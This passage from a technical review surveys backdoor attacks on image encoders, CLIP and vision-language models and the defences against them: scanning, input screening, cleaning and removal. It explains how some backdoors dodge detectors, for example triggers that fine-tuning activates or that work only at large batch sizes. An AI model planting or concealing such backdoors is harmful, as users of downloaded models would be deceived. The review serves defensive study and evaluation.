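In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a CLIP model. Fine-tuning activates it, even though the attacker doesn't know which images the user will train on. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate stayed above 94% across different fine-tuning methods, learning rates and training lengths. The downloaded model passed seven detectors, including Neural Cleanse, while all seven flagged two older attacks whose triggers already worked. The researchers conclude that their attack bypasses existing defences, but they report no scan of the model after fine-tuning, when the trigger works. These tests therefore show only that scanning the downloaded model is not enough. *Poison-then-Hide* describes another backdoor in vision encoders that fine-tuning activates.

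The case described by Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Overflow*, depends on how the user runs the model. It concerns mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of an image to a few of them. To keep the load even, each expert accepts only a limited number of pieces:

capacity = (pieces in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

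With 8,000 pieces, 8 experts and a factor of 1.05, each expert can process up to 1,050 pieces. If the factor falls to 0.3, the limit is 300, and the remaining pieces skip that layer's experts. Many systems lower the factor to save computation. The researchers built models in which one layer suppressed the backdoor as long as its experts had enough capacity. The backdoor was almost inactive when the model processed 32 images or fewer at a time, but it usually worked when the model processed 128.

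Zou and colleagues scanned four backdoored models with Neural Cleanse, using small batches as an auditor normally would, and got anomaly indices of 1.37, 1.94, 2.05 and 2.62. The two above the threshold of 2 were both for traffic-sign models, and in both the scanner identified the wrong class as the attacker's target, so these look like false alarms. The paper gives no index for clean traffic-sign models, so we can't tell how often Neural Cleanse would flag them. The code and settings that come with the model specify the lower capacity factor for large batches, so reading them could reveal that the model behaves differently under load. Zou and colleagues also recommend repeating security tests at different batch sizes and capacity factors, including ones that make pieces of the input skip experts.

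These results suggest that users should scan a model in the form and settings in which they will run it. If they fine-tune the model, the scan should follow the last round of training. If they compress it or store its weights at lower precision, they should scan that version, with the batch sizes and serving software of the real system. They should scan again after any later change to the model or these settings. Scanning the original download is still useful, because it can catch an ordinary backdoor before the user spends time on training.

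Scanning a model in the form in which it will be run doesn't guarantee detection. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on users who adapt a model by visual prompt learning. These users leave the weights unchanged and learn a border of pixels that, when added to every image, makes the model perform a new task. The backdoor acts only when an image has both the border and the trigger. Yang and colleagues scanned six backdoored models with the border in place, and all six passed both Neural Cleanse (with anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45) and ABS.

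The researchers attribute this to the backdoor being inactive without the border, but the border was present in these scans. A simpler explanation fits three of the six models. Their trigger moves each image to the next class in the list, so no single class attracts every image, and a search for such a class should fail. The other three send all triggered images to one class, which is the case Neural Cleanse was designed for, so it is unclear why it missed them.

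A third detector, MNTD, flagged two of the six models. It trains many small classifiers to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their outputs, and 98% and 100% of these classifiers classified those two as backdoored. For the other four, 2% to 40% did. Yang and colleagues had to train 400 small models as examples for it. Feng and colleagues calculate that MNTD would need 4,096 encoders as examples, half of them backdoored, and that one contrastive backdoored encoder can take 48 hours to train. At that rate, training the backdoored half alone would take about 11 years on one machine.

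Comparing the download with the publisher's original might have been more useful than any of these scans. One of the backdoored models classified 72.0% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the original. That gap would be enough to show that the file was not an unmodified copy. Where no original exists, a scan of the final model that finds nothing is evidence only against the kinds of trigger that the scanner can reconstruct, and for some backdoors there are proofs that no efficient scan can find them.

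## Screening images while the model is in use

An attacker must show the model an image with the trigger to use a backdoor, even if no scan can find the backdoor in the weights. A user can therefore screen each image and either reject those that seem to carry a trigger or try to clean them. The user doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so the screen has to rely on how the model reacts to the image.

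### Tests designed for classifiers

The best-known early screen is STRIP, which uses the fact that a typical trigger overrides everything else in the picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, describe these steps:

1. Blend copies of the incoming image with random clean images.
2. Run the classifier on all the blends.
3. Measure the entropy of the predictions, that is, how random they are. It is 0 if the classifier is certain of the same label every time, and 3.3 bits if the predictions spread evenly over ten classes.
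4. Flag the image if the entropy is below a threshold, which the user sets with clean images.

In one example, the attacker had trained a digit classifier to label any image with a small square in the corner as a 7. The researchers blended a picture of an 8 with pictures of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the predictions varied. When they added the square to the 8, the classifier labelled all four blends as 7. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, STRIP missed less than 1% of triggered images overall. The tests used small classifiers for digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 images.

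TeCo, a later method, corrupts the image in several ways, such as noise, blur and compression, and increases the strength of each corruption until the predicted label changes. The label of a clean image tends to change at a similar strength for each type of corruption. A triggered image may keep its label under heavy blur but lose it under slight noise that destroys the trigger. TeCo flags images for which this strength varies widely between types of corruption.

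STRIP assumes that the trigger works on any image. Some attacks generate a different trigger for each image, and the trigger for one image doesn't work on another, so blending can switch it off. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, designed Beatrix for such attacks. It examines the classifier's internal features and checks which of them are active together, using a table of products called a Gram matrix:

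G_ij = Σ_k a_ik × a_jk

Beatrix measures how strongly pairs of features are active at the same positions in an image. For features i and j, it computes G_ij = Σ_k a_ik a_jk, where a_ik is the activity of feature i at position k. Suppose feature 1 has activities 1, 0 and 1 at three positions. If feature 2 also has 1, 0 and 1, then G₁₂ is 2. If feature 2 has 0, 2 and 0, G₁₂ is 0, but its average activity is the same, so a detector that compares only averages could not distinguish the two cases. Beatrix learns the normal range of G values for each class from a small set of clean images, and flags an image whose values are abnormal for its predicted class. On image-specific triggers it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method.

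All three tests depend on a predicted class, which an encoder doesn't provide. They also need changes to work on segmentation models, which produce a label or mask value for every pixel.

### Masking the image step by step

*BackdoorIDS*, published in March 2026, needs only the image and the suspect encoder. It relies on Huang, Li and colleagues' observation that a trigger takes almost all of a backdoored encoder's attention, so hiding other parts of the image hardly changes the embedding. Once enough of the trigger is hidden, attention returns to the ordinary content and the embedding jumps. The embedding of a clean image changes more gradually.

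1. Divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid and hide the 256 squares one after another in random order. Use only the first three quarters of this sequence, because even a clean image's embedding changes sharply when little of it remains.
2. Compute the embedding of every partly hidden image.
3. Find the average cosine distance among the first five embeddings, and multiply it by a constant s to get a radius. The researchers set s to 5 for small encoders and 50 for CLIP and larger models.
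4. Group the embeddings with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points lying within the radius of one another.
5. Flag the image if the embeddings form more than one group.

For example, suppose s is 50 and the first five embeddings of a triggered image are 0.001 apart on average. The radius is then 0.05, so a later jump of 0.4 splits the sequence into two groups. If the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.01 apart, the radius is 0.5, and gradual changes stay within one group.

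Huang and colleagues tested the method with triggers on 5% of the images. The attacks included BadEncoder, DRUPE, BadCLIP and the one by Liu and Zhang that DECREE had failed to detect. DRUPE makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble those of clean ones, and BadCLIP plants an optimised patch trigger in CLIP. When measuring accuracy, the researchers counted every flagged image as an error, even if it was clean.

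| Attack and model | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Clean accuracy, before and after screening | ASR, before and after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, small encoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 79.1%, 65.7% | 99.5%, 4.5% |
| DRUPE, small encoder | 82.8% | 19.2% | 75.0%, 56.0% | 83.1%, 7.6% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 57.5%, 42.5% | 99.6%, 6.9% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 61.4%, 46.9% | 100%, 4.1% |
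| Liu and Zhang's attack, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 85.3, 68.7 (a caption-quality score) | 99.0%, 3.0% |

BackdoorIDS caught nearly all the triggers, including the faint whole-image noise that Liu and Zhang used, but it also rejected between a sixth and more than a quarter of clean images, which few users could accept. Its lower detection rate for DRUPE is less serious than it looks, because the triggers it missed worked only about half the time.

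A coarser 8 × 8 grid cut the false-alarm rate for the CLIP vision transformer from 25.8% to 6.7%, but also lowered the detection rate from 95.8% to 86.4%. Both rates varied by less than two percentage points across ten random orders of hiding. JPEG compression below a quality setting of 40 made detection fail completely on the same model. Screening took 0.2 seconds per image for CLIP and 3.2 seconds for LLaVA-1.5, which itself took 9.9 seconds to process an image.

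### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

If a trigger gives a picture of a cat the embedding of an aeroplane, anything that tries to redraw the picture from that embedding should get it wrong. DeDe, the detector that did little better than chance on ImageNet-100 in an earlier comparison, is based on this idea. Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, train a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into images, for the particular encoder under suspicion:

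1. Collect unlabelled images. They can come from a public dataset, and up to 1% of them may be poisoned.
2. Hide 90% of each image. Train the decoder to rebuild the whole image from the suspect encoder's embedding and the visible 10%, which helps it with colours and texture.
3. When a new image arrives, hide 99% of it, so that the decoder has to rely mainly on the embedding.
4. Flag the image if the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image is more than 1.5 times the average during training.

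In the main tests, half of the images carried triggers. The last column shows the result when the decoder was trained on a different dataset from the one used to plant the backdoor.

| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | AUC | AUC, decoder trained on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CTRL (trigger hidden in image frequencies) | 87.2% | 12.8% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
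| DRUPE | 97.6% | 2.4% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP Backdoor (poisoned images and captions) | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BadCLIP | 85.0% | 14.9% | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The first two percentages in every row add up to 100% or almost 100%. This happens when a detector flags exactly as many images as there are triggered ones, so the threshold probably wasn't the 1.5 rule. A real user doesn't know how many triggered images to expect and would have to choose the threshold another way. The AUCs don't depend on this choice.

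Screening with DeDe lowered the ASR to 5% or less for four of the attacks and to 30.5% for BadCLIP. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points, but this is not comparable with the losses for BackdoorIDS because the researchers can't have counted the clean images that DeDe flagged as errors. In the BadCLIP test, DeDe flagged 14.9% of clean images, but accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

Other teams could not reproduce these results. When Huang and colleagues ran DeDe, it caught 89% of triggered images for BadEncoder but 55% for BadCLIP on a vision transformer, with 28% of clean images flagged. Against Liu and Zhang's attack, it caught 7% of triggered images and flagged 30% of clean ones, which is worse than guessing.

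DeDe probably does poorly in some tests because its decoder doesn't rely enough on the embedding. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, tested this by shrinking the trigger on images of 32 × 32 pixels. With a trigger size of 4, the visible squares contained enough of the original image for the decoder to rebuild it well despite the false embedding. DeDe's AUC fell to 0.82 while the ASR was still 96%. *DEFUSE* also attributes poor detection to larger images, since DeDe did poorly in the paper's own tests at 224 × 224 pixels. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues used images of that size for CLIP and reported nearly perfect detection for one of the two attacks.

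DEFUSE, published in August 2026, is designed to avoid both problems. It redraws the image from the embedding alone, then compares the content of the original and redrawn images instead of their pixels.

1. Take a public image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, which normally draws pictures from text. Train part of it further so that it accepts the suspect encoder's embeddings in place of text.
2. Compute the embedding of the incoming image with the suspect encoder, and have the generator draw a picture from it.
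3. Compute embeddings of the original and the drawn picture with a trusted encoder, DINOv2, and take their cosine similarity.
4. Flag the image if the similarity is below a threshold, by default 0.1.

The generator has already learned what natural images look like, so it draws a plausible picture even from an embedding that contains little detail. A picture generated from a cat image's embedding may show a different cat or pose. For three attacks, using DINOv2 to compare content gave AUCs between 0.90 and 1.00, while comparing pixels gave AUCs between 0.61 and 0.74.

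Across seven attacks on CLIP and small encoders, DEFUSE caught 75.5% to 98.0% of triggered images, and 77.0% to 92.3% of the images it flagged were triggered. About half of the test images were probably triggered, judging by weaker detectors' scores of about 0.5 on a measure where random guessing scores the fraction of images that are triggered. If so, DEFUSE also flagged 8% to 23% of clean images.

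Chen and colleagues report false alarms for specialised images. Their generator was trained only on ordinary photographs, so these tests also show whether the method transfers to new kinds of images.

| Images | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 87% | 17% | 0.90 |
| Skin lesions | 97% | 8% | 0.98 |
| Aerial photographs, first dataset | 80% | 2% | 0.96 |
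| Aerial photographs, second dataset | 89% | 10% | 0.95 |

The best threshold varies between datasets. It rises roughly in line with the average similarity between original and redrawn images, so a user can estimate it from that average. An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add noise designed to raise the similarity. This reduced the AUC to 0.78, and adding random noise to the incoming images brought it back to 0.90. The main practical drawback is computation, because every check runs a large image generator for about 20 steps.

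### Comparing the embedding with those of trusted encoders

The Platonic Defense, from June 2026, needs no pictures to be redrawn. It builds on a conjecture called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which large models trained separately come to represent the world in similar ways. If two trusted encoders agree about an image and the suspect encoder disagrees, the image may contain a trigger. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, turn this into a test:

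1. Choose trusted encoders. The default pair is DINOv2 and the image part of SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images and captions like CLIP.
2. Compute embeddings of many clean images with the suspect and the trusted encoders.
3. Train a small network to recognise whether the suspect's embedding and the trusted embeddings come from the same image. For each matched set, it also sees four mismatched ones, for example with the suspect's embedding taken from another picture.
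4. Compute the energy of each incoming image with this network, and flag the image if the energy is high.

The energy E is a single number for how badly the embeddings fit together:

−E = α × (average over trusted encoders k of cos(h_s, h_k)) + β

Here h_s and h_k are the suspect's embedding and the k-th trusted embedding after the network has converted them to a common form. The conversion is needed because encoders produce embeddings of different lengths, which can't be compared directly. The network learns α and β during training. The user needs the suspect's embeddings but not its weights, so the method can be used with an encoder that runs on someone else's server.

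The researchers planted seven kinds of backdoor in DINO, an image encoder, and two in CLIP. The method's AUC ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 for DINO, with a mean of 0.94, and was about 0.95 for CLIP. They report AUCs instead of detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold, so a user can't tell from the paper how many clean images the method would reject.

An attacker might also have tampered with the trusted encoders. In a test with four trusted encoders, compromising one left the attack success rate at 0% in three cases, but at 25.7% when that encoder was SigLIP 2. With two compromised, the rate ranged from 0% to 78.2%. The defence therefore depends heavily on which encoders the user trusts, and verifying each encoder's hash matters more than adding a few extra encoders.

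### What the Platonic Defense's guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the AUC. Let γ be the average energy of mismatched sets minus that of matched sets. Let κ measure how widely the energies spread around their averages. For normally distributed energies, κ is the standard deviation. Then

AUC ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−γ² / 8κ²)

The proof puts the threshold halfway between the two averages and bounds the chance that an energy falls on the wrong side. An appendix derives a tighter bound, 1 − exp(−γ² / 4κ²), directly from the difference between two energies. The table compares both bounds with the true AUC for normally distributed energies.

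| Gap γ | Main bound | Tighter bound | True AUC if energies are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2κ | −0.21 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 4κ | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 8κ | 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The main bound is worse than guessing until the gap exceeds about 3.3κ. According to the paper, the condition on the spread holds automatically with κ = (b − a)/2 if all energies lie between two numbers a and b. But the gap between two averages in that interval is at most b − a, or 2κ, so with this κ the main bound is always negative and the tighter one never exceeds 0.63. To get a useful guarantee, a user has to show that the energies spread much less than this κ allows.

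A second result is that, for an ideal energy function, the gap is at least the mutual information between the suspect's embeddings and the trusted ones, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Encoders that represent images in similar ways therefore give a larger gap, which is the link to the Platonic hypothesis. However, the trained network only approximates the ideal function.

Both results concern mismatched sets, in which the suspect's embedding comes from a different image chosen at random. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the target, and a target that resembles the true content, such as a van for a lorry, should produce a smaller disagreement than a random image would. Only experiments can test the assumption that real backdoors look like these mismatches.

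The experiments partly support the theorem. In one comparison, the network's AUC was 0.9999 for a CLIP backdoor and 0.9988 for a DINO backdoor called Noisy Alignment, apparently measured on mismatched sets. The AUCs were about 0.95 against the actual backdoors. Real backdoors were easy to detect in most cases, but harder than the cases the theorem covers.

### Cleaning images instead of rejecting them

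Cleaning an image avoids having to reject it, which matters in a car that can't ignore what its camera sees. ZIP and SampDetox add noise to the image or otherwise degrade it, then restore it with an image generator to try to remove the trigger. In Huang and colleagues' tests on the CLIP vision transformer, ASR was 54.7% with ZIP and 46.6% with SampDetox, against 4.1% with BackdoorIDS. Clean accuracy was 47.5% and 49.3%, only slightly better than the 46.9% that remained after BackdoorIDS rejected a quarter of clean images.

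DEFUSE can also replace the incoming image with a partly redrawn one. This reduced the attack success rate of CLIP Backdoor from 95.2% to 8.0% and of BadCLIP from 88.9% to 0%. But the model attacked with CLIP Backdoor then classified only 22.0% of triggered images correctly, compared with 62.9% of clean images, and the model attacked with BadCLIP classified only 28.4% correctly, compared with 60.1% of clean images.

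The Platonic Defense cleans the embedding rather than the image. Its second version is trained to restore embeddings of clean images after noise has been added, with help from the trusted encoders. It then moves a suspect embedding towards the one inferred from the trusted encoders. Across the seven backdoors in DINO, this lowered the average ASR from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 77.5%. For the CLIP backdoors, the ASR fell to 0%, with an accuracy of 54.8% on triggered images and 64.0% on clean ones.

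These results depend on the trusted encoders. Chen and colleagues also tried to clean embeddings with DeDe's decoder by adjusting each embedding until the decoder rebuilt the image well. In one setting with a backdoored DINO encoder, this reduced the ASR from 100% to 22.5%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 88.4% to 47.4%. Across all settings, DINO classified at most 0.2% of triggered images correctly and CLIP at most 1.7%. This is probably because a good reconstruction gives little information about the embedding that a clean encoder would have produced.

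### Using the trusted encoders directly

For the tasks in these experiments, a user who has DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 and trusts them could delete the suspect model and build a classifier directly on the trusted encoders, which would be simpler and safer than cleaning the suspect model's embeddings. The suspect model was DINO, DINOv2 is its direct successor, and the task was to classify ordinary photographs. Clean accuracy rose after cleaning, which suggests that the corrected embeddings contain information from the trusted encoders.

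The suspect model is worth protecting when it can do something the trusted ones can't, such as outlining tumours, or when a company has already built a system around its embeddings. A classifier trained on one encoder's embeddings doesn't work with another's. The trusted encoders then only need to detect a badly wrong embedding, which is easier than outlining a tumour.

General encoders also tend to be weakest on specialised images. If DINOv2 can't distinguish the details in a type of scan, its embeddings will match the specialist encoder's poorly on many clean scans, and the energy gap will shrink. DEFUSE reached AUCs of 0.90 on X-rays and 0.98 on skin lesions, which shows that DINOv2 can be a useful reference outside ordinary photographs. But the triggers in those tests had to change the embedding's whole meaning. If a backdoor made the specialist encoder represent a benign lesion as malignant,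 DINOv2 might barely be able to distinguish the two embeddings.

For a specialist version of a public model, the public original is a closer reference. A user of a medical SAM 2 could compare its embeddings with those from Meta's original, using clean images to learn how much the specialist training normally changes them. None of these studies tested this comparison, or any of the four encoder methods on SAM. A trigger that erases one car from the output may change only a few of the embeddings in SAM's grid, and averaging over the grid could hide the change.

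### Why most alarms are false

A detector that seems accurate in a balanced test can be almost useless when triggers are rare. Suppose that 1 image in 10,000 carries a trigger, and that the detector catches 95% of triggered images and flags 5% of clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0019

or about 1 in 500. In a million images, the detector raises 95 real alarms and 49,995 false ones. If half of the images were triggered, as in the tests of DeDe, 95% of the alarms from the same detector would be real.

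The next table applies the same calculation to published results, with 100 triggered images in a million.

| Detector and test | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, 99% caught and 1% false alarms | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| DeDe, DRUPE attack, its makers' test | 98 | 23,998 | 1 in 247 |
| DEFUSE, first aerial dataset | 80 | 19,998 | 1 in 251 |
| BackdoorIDS, CLIP vision transformer, 8 × 8 grid | 86 | 66,693 | 1 in 773 |
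| BackdoorIDS, same model, 16 × 16 grid | 96 | 257,574 | 1 in 2,689 |

A detector that catches 95% of triggers would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be real. Measuring a rate that low requires tens of thousands of clean images, which should come from the place where the model will run. Video increases the number of false alarms. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour, and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 4,500 of them.

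The user therefore has to decide in advance what happens to a flagged image. Sending 5% of images to a slower trusted model may be practical, but sending them to a person usually isn't. A second detector can also reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, flagging only the images that both detectors flag makes about 1 alarm in 29 real and still catches 90% of triggers. In practice the improvement will be smaller because the detectors will share some mistakes, since a cluttered picture is hard for most of them.

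Flagged images are more informative as a group than individually, because triggered images have something in common and false alarms mostly don't. The DEFUSE experiments included a collection in which only 1% of the images had triggers, and each defence could remove at most 10% of the collection. DEFUSE alone found between 39% and 93% of the triggered images, depending on the attack. A further classifier, trained with 10,000 clean images to recognise the triggered ones, found at least 99.8% for all four attacks. A user can similarly save flagged images and look for a repeated patch or object, although collecting enough examples would take far longer if only 1 image in 10,000 were triggered. Finding the trigger is more useful than any single alarm, because the user can then paste it onto clean images and measure what the model does.

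## Removing a backdoor from the weights

A user who finds or suspects a backdoor can try to train or edit it out of the model. This requires access to the weights and usually some trusted images, but often no knowledge of the trigger. Researchers developed many of these methods on small image classifiers, and several that worked there left the backdoor almost intact in CLIP and vision-language models.

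### Clean fine-tuning

The simplest attempt is to train the suspect model further on trusted images. These images never contain the trigger, so the backdoor causes no errors that training could correct. The earlier example with two numbers shows the problem. Write the backdoored model's score as a + w × b, where w = 10 and b is 0 for every clean image. Training changes w in proportion to its effect on the score, which is

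∂(a + w × b) / ∂w = b = 0

so w stays at 10 however long the training lasts.

Real networks don't separate clean and triggered images so neatly, and clean fine-tuning weakens some backdoors but barely affects others. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested it on CIFAR-10 classifiers with 2,500 clean images. The average ASR over ten attacks fell from 95.7% to 38.8%, but the ASR for individual attacks after fine-tuning ranged from 1.2% to 93.9%. For a trigger blended into the whole image, 100 passes through the clean images lowered the ASR only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The model already classified these images well, so the loss was small and the weights barely changed. The weights of the neurons most involved in the backdoor changed no more than those of other neurons.

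The results on large models are no better. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, planted backdoors that made LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL output a fixed sentence when an image carried the trigger. Clean fine-tuning left the attack success rate above 83% for five of six attacks when LLaVA-1.5 described images. When Qwen3-VL answered questions, fine-tuning cut one attack's success rate to 0.2%, but the model's score on clean images fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

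In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) had more success with labelled images. They trained the image encoder of a backdoored CLIP model on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, which cut the ASR to 0.2% or less for all four attacks and raised accuracy from about 19% to 41%. The low starting accuracy probably helped, because an encoder with so much left to learn changes more during training than a strong one. Attackers have since found ways to plant backdoors that fine-tuning activates. Abbasi and colleagues also warn that backdoors written directly into the weights can survive fine-tuning, and the SAM 2 backdoor described earlier kept working after further training on clean images.

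### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning in 2018. It assumes that a backdoor uses units of the network that ordinary images leave idle:

1. Run the trusted images through the model and record the average activity of each unit in one of the last layers.
2. Remove the quietest units one after another until clean accuracy begins to suffer.
3. Train the smaller network on the trusted images to recover the lost accuracy.

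Fine-pruning fails when the backdoor uses units that the model also needs for ordinary images. In the 2023 CIFAR-10 comparison, the attack success rate after fine-pruning was 0.8% for a simple patch but 78.7% for an attack whose poisoned images had correct labels. Clean accuracy was fine in both cases, so checking it would not have shown which repair had worked.

The outcome is also hard to predict from one model to the next. In the image-description tests by Yang and colleagues, fine-pruning cut the ASR of a patch backdoor to 0.6% in LLaVA-1.5 but left it at 96.9% in Qwen3-VL. Two later pruning methods, ANP and CLP, did worse on Qwen3-VL, leaving the ASR above 93% for every attack. ANP removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights, and CLP removes channels that can strongly amplify their input.

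Pruning may also work poorly on transformers because a backdoor may not be confined to a small set of units. Karayalçin and colleagues found that most of a backdoor in their vision transformers lay along a single direction of the internal activations. Such a direction can span many units, each of which the model also uses for ordinary inputs.

### Fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation

Zhu, Wei and colleagues proposed FT-SAM in 2023 to make fine-tuning on clean data move the weights further. "SAM" here stands for sharpness-aware minimisation, not the Segment Anything Model.

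At each step, FT-SAM temporarily shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on a batch of clean images. It computes the gradient at the shifted position and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The shift of weight i is

shiftᵢ = ρ × wᵢ² gᵢ / √(Σⱼ wⱼ² gⱼ²)

where g is the gradient of the clean loss and ρ sets the overall size of the shift. Large weights shift most. If two weights are 2 and 0.1 and have the same gradient, the first shifts 400 times as far as the second, because 2² / 0.1² = 400. The researchers chose this rule because neurons involved in a backdoor tended to have large weights. The shifted model makes more errors on clean images, so its gradients are larger and training can leave the solution that the attacker reached.

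On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM reduced the average attack success rate to 2.5%, compared with 38.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, while clean accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.1%. This was the best result among the nine defences compared. But a year later, other researchers showed that models repaired this way quickly relearn the backdoor.

### Adversarial unlearning

Adversarial unlearning gives the model something to correct. It searches for a change to the images that fools the model, as a trigger would, and trains the model to answer correctly anyway:

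minimise over θ: clean loss + max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y)

Here θ is the weights, δ is a change of limited size, and y is the true label. The inner search looks for the most harmful δ, and the outer training adjusts θ to make that δ harmless. I-BAU, a 2022 version, looks for a single δ that works on many images, as most triggers do.

Published results for I-BAU disagree sharply. In the 2023 comparison, it left an average ASR of 5.7%, and 1.3% against SIG, an attack that adds faint stripes to correctly labelled images. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 93.6% against SIG after I-BAU. Both studies used CIFAR-10, similar networks and the same amount of clean data, so the difference may come from the training settings or the strength of the attack. A method's published ASR is not a reliable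 guide to its performance on another model without testing it there.

The 2026 paper argues that ordinary adversarial changes differ too much from triggers, so training against them removes only part of the backdoor. Its own method, BI-BAU, searches for changes that make the backdoored model treat an image as the attacker's target, while a clean model would still recognise the image's real content. The user has no clean model, so BI-BAU uses the partly repaired model instead and alternates between improving the images and improving the model. It also penalises changes to weights that matter for clean images.

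BI-BAU needs labelled clean images, and one of its two versions also needs to know the attacker's target class. In tests on the CLIP image encoder ViT-B/32, which had been trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the clean images amounted to 5% of the training set.

| CLIP encoder, average over ten attacks | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 95.2% | 85.4% |
| BI-BAU, target class known | 89.5% | 2.9% |
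| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 87.1% | 5.4% |

Accuracy fell by six to eight points on average, but some losses were much larger. Against SIG, it fell from 94.8% to 72.3% even when the target class was known. The method has trouble when the backdoor relies on the same features as ordinary recognition. When the researchers designed attacks on a smaller classifier to increase this overlap, BI-BAU still removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell by 17.6 points.

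If trigger inversion has already produced a likely trigger, the inner search is unnecessary. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) pastes the reconstructed trigger onto labelled clean images and briefly trains the model to give the right labels. This reduced the attack success rate to below 10% for every attack tested and kept clean accuracy within one point of the original.

### CleanCLIP and its successors

CLIP learns to match images with captions, so an attacker who puts a trigger on 1,500 pictures and captions them all "a photo of a banana" ties the trigger to that phrase. Bansal and colleagues found that more training of the same kind on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs hardly helped, and the attack success rate stayed at 98% or more for three of four attacks.

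CleanCLIP adds a second loss:

loss = λ₁ × image–caption loss + λ₂ × self-supervised loss

The self-supervised loss compares each image with an altered copy and each caption with a reworded copy, so the model has to learn what an image contains without using its caption. With both losses, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to between 0.1% and 11.1%, and clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the backdoored model's. The self-supervised loss alone cut the ASR below 1% but reduced accuracy from about 19% to between 11% and 13%, because the model lost part of the link between images and captions.

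The researchers had trained these weak models on three million image-text pairs. They also poisoned OpenAI's released CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million pairs. CleanCLIP lowered the poisoned model's attack success rate from 94.6% to 17% and its accuracy from 58.4% to 57.0%.

BadCLIP, the 2024 attack with an optimised patch, overtook this result. It is designed to resist fine-tuning by placing triggered images close to the target in CLIP's embedding space. Two defences from the same year tried to do better than CleanCLIP. *CleanerCLIP* (2024) adds training examples with deliberately altered meanings. *Perturb and Recover* (2024), or PAR, pushes the embeddings away from those of the poisoned model:

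loss = image–caption loss − distance from the poisoned model's embeddings

Perturb and Recover (PAR) fine-tunes the model to move away from its backdoored version up to a set distance, after which training only restores accuracy. The method relies on the assumption that a large enough change breaks the backdoor, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, compared these defences against BadCLIP on several CLIP models. Clean accuracy is for ImageNet.

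| Defence | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: ASR | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: ASR | ViT-B/32: accuracy | ViT-B/32: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 98.4% | 66.8% | 99.9% | 61.0% | 99.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.2% | 86.0% | 63.0% | 83.8% | 54.7% | 91.6% |
| CleanCLIP | 54.2% | 75.2% | 61.9% | 80.3% | 53.2% | 79.4% |
| CleanerCLIP | 51.7% | 21.2% | 58.8% | 31.2% | 53.6% | 64.6% |
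| PAR | 51.0% | 17.8% | 58.0% | 18.1% | 50.8% | 76.4% |
| InverTune | 55.3% | 0.5% | 59.8% | 0.1% | 54.8% | 0.2% |

CleanerCLIP and PAR looked promising on ResNet-50, but neither was of much use on ViT-B/32, even though it is a transformer like ViT-B/16. InverTune, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, is the only one that worked on all three. It first finds out what the attacker was aiming at:

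1. Compute one small change that makes the model misclassify as many clean images as possible, and see which label gains most. In a model with the target "mushroom", that label's share rose by 97 points and the next one's by 2.
2. Search for a trigger that moves images towards this label.
3. Find the neurons that react to the trigger, and train only those until they respond alike to images with and without it. A second loss keeps the model's behaviour on clean images the same.

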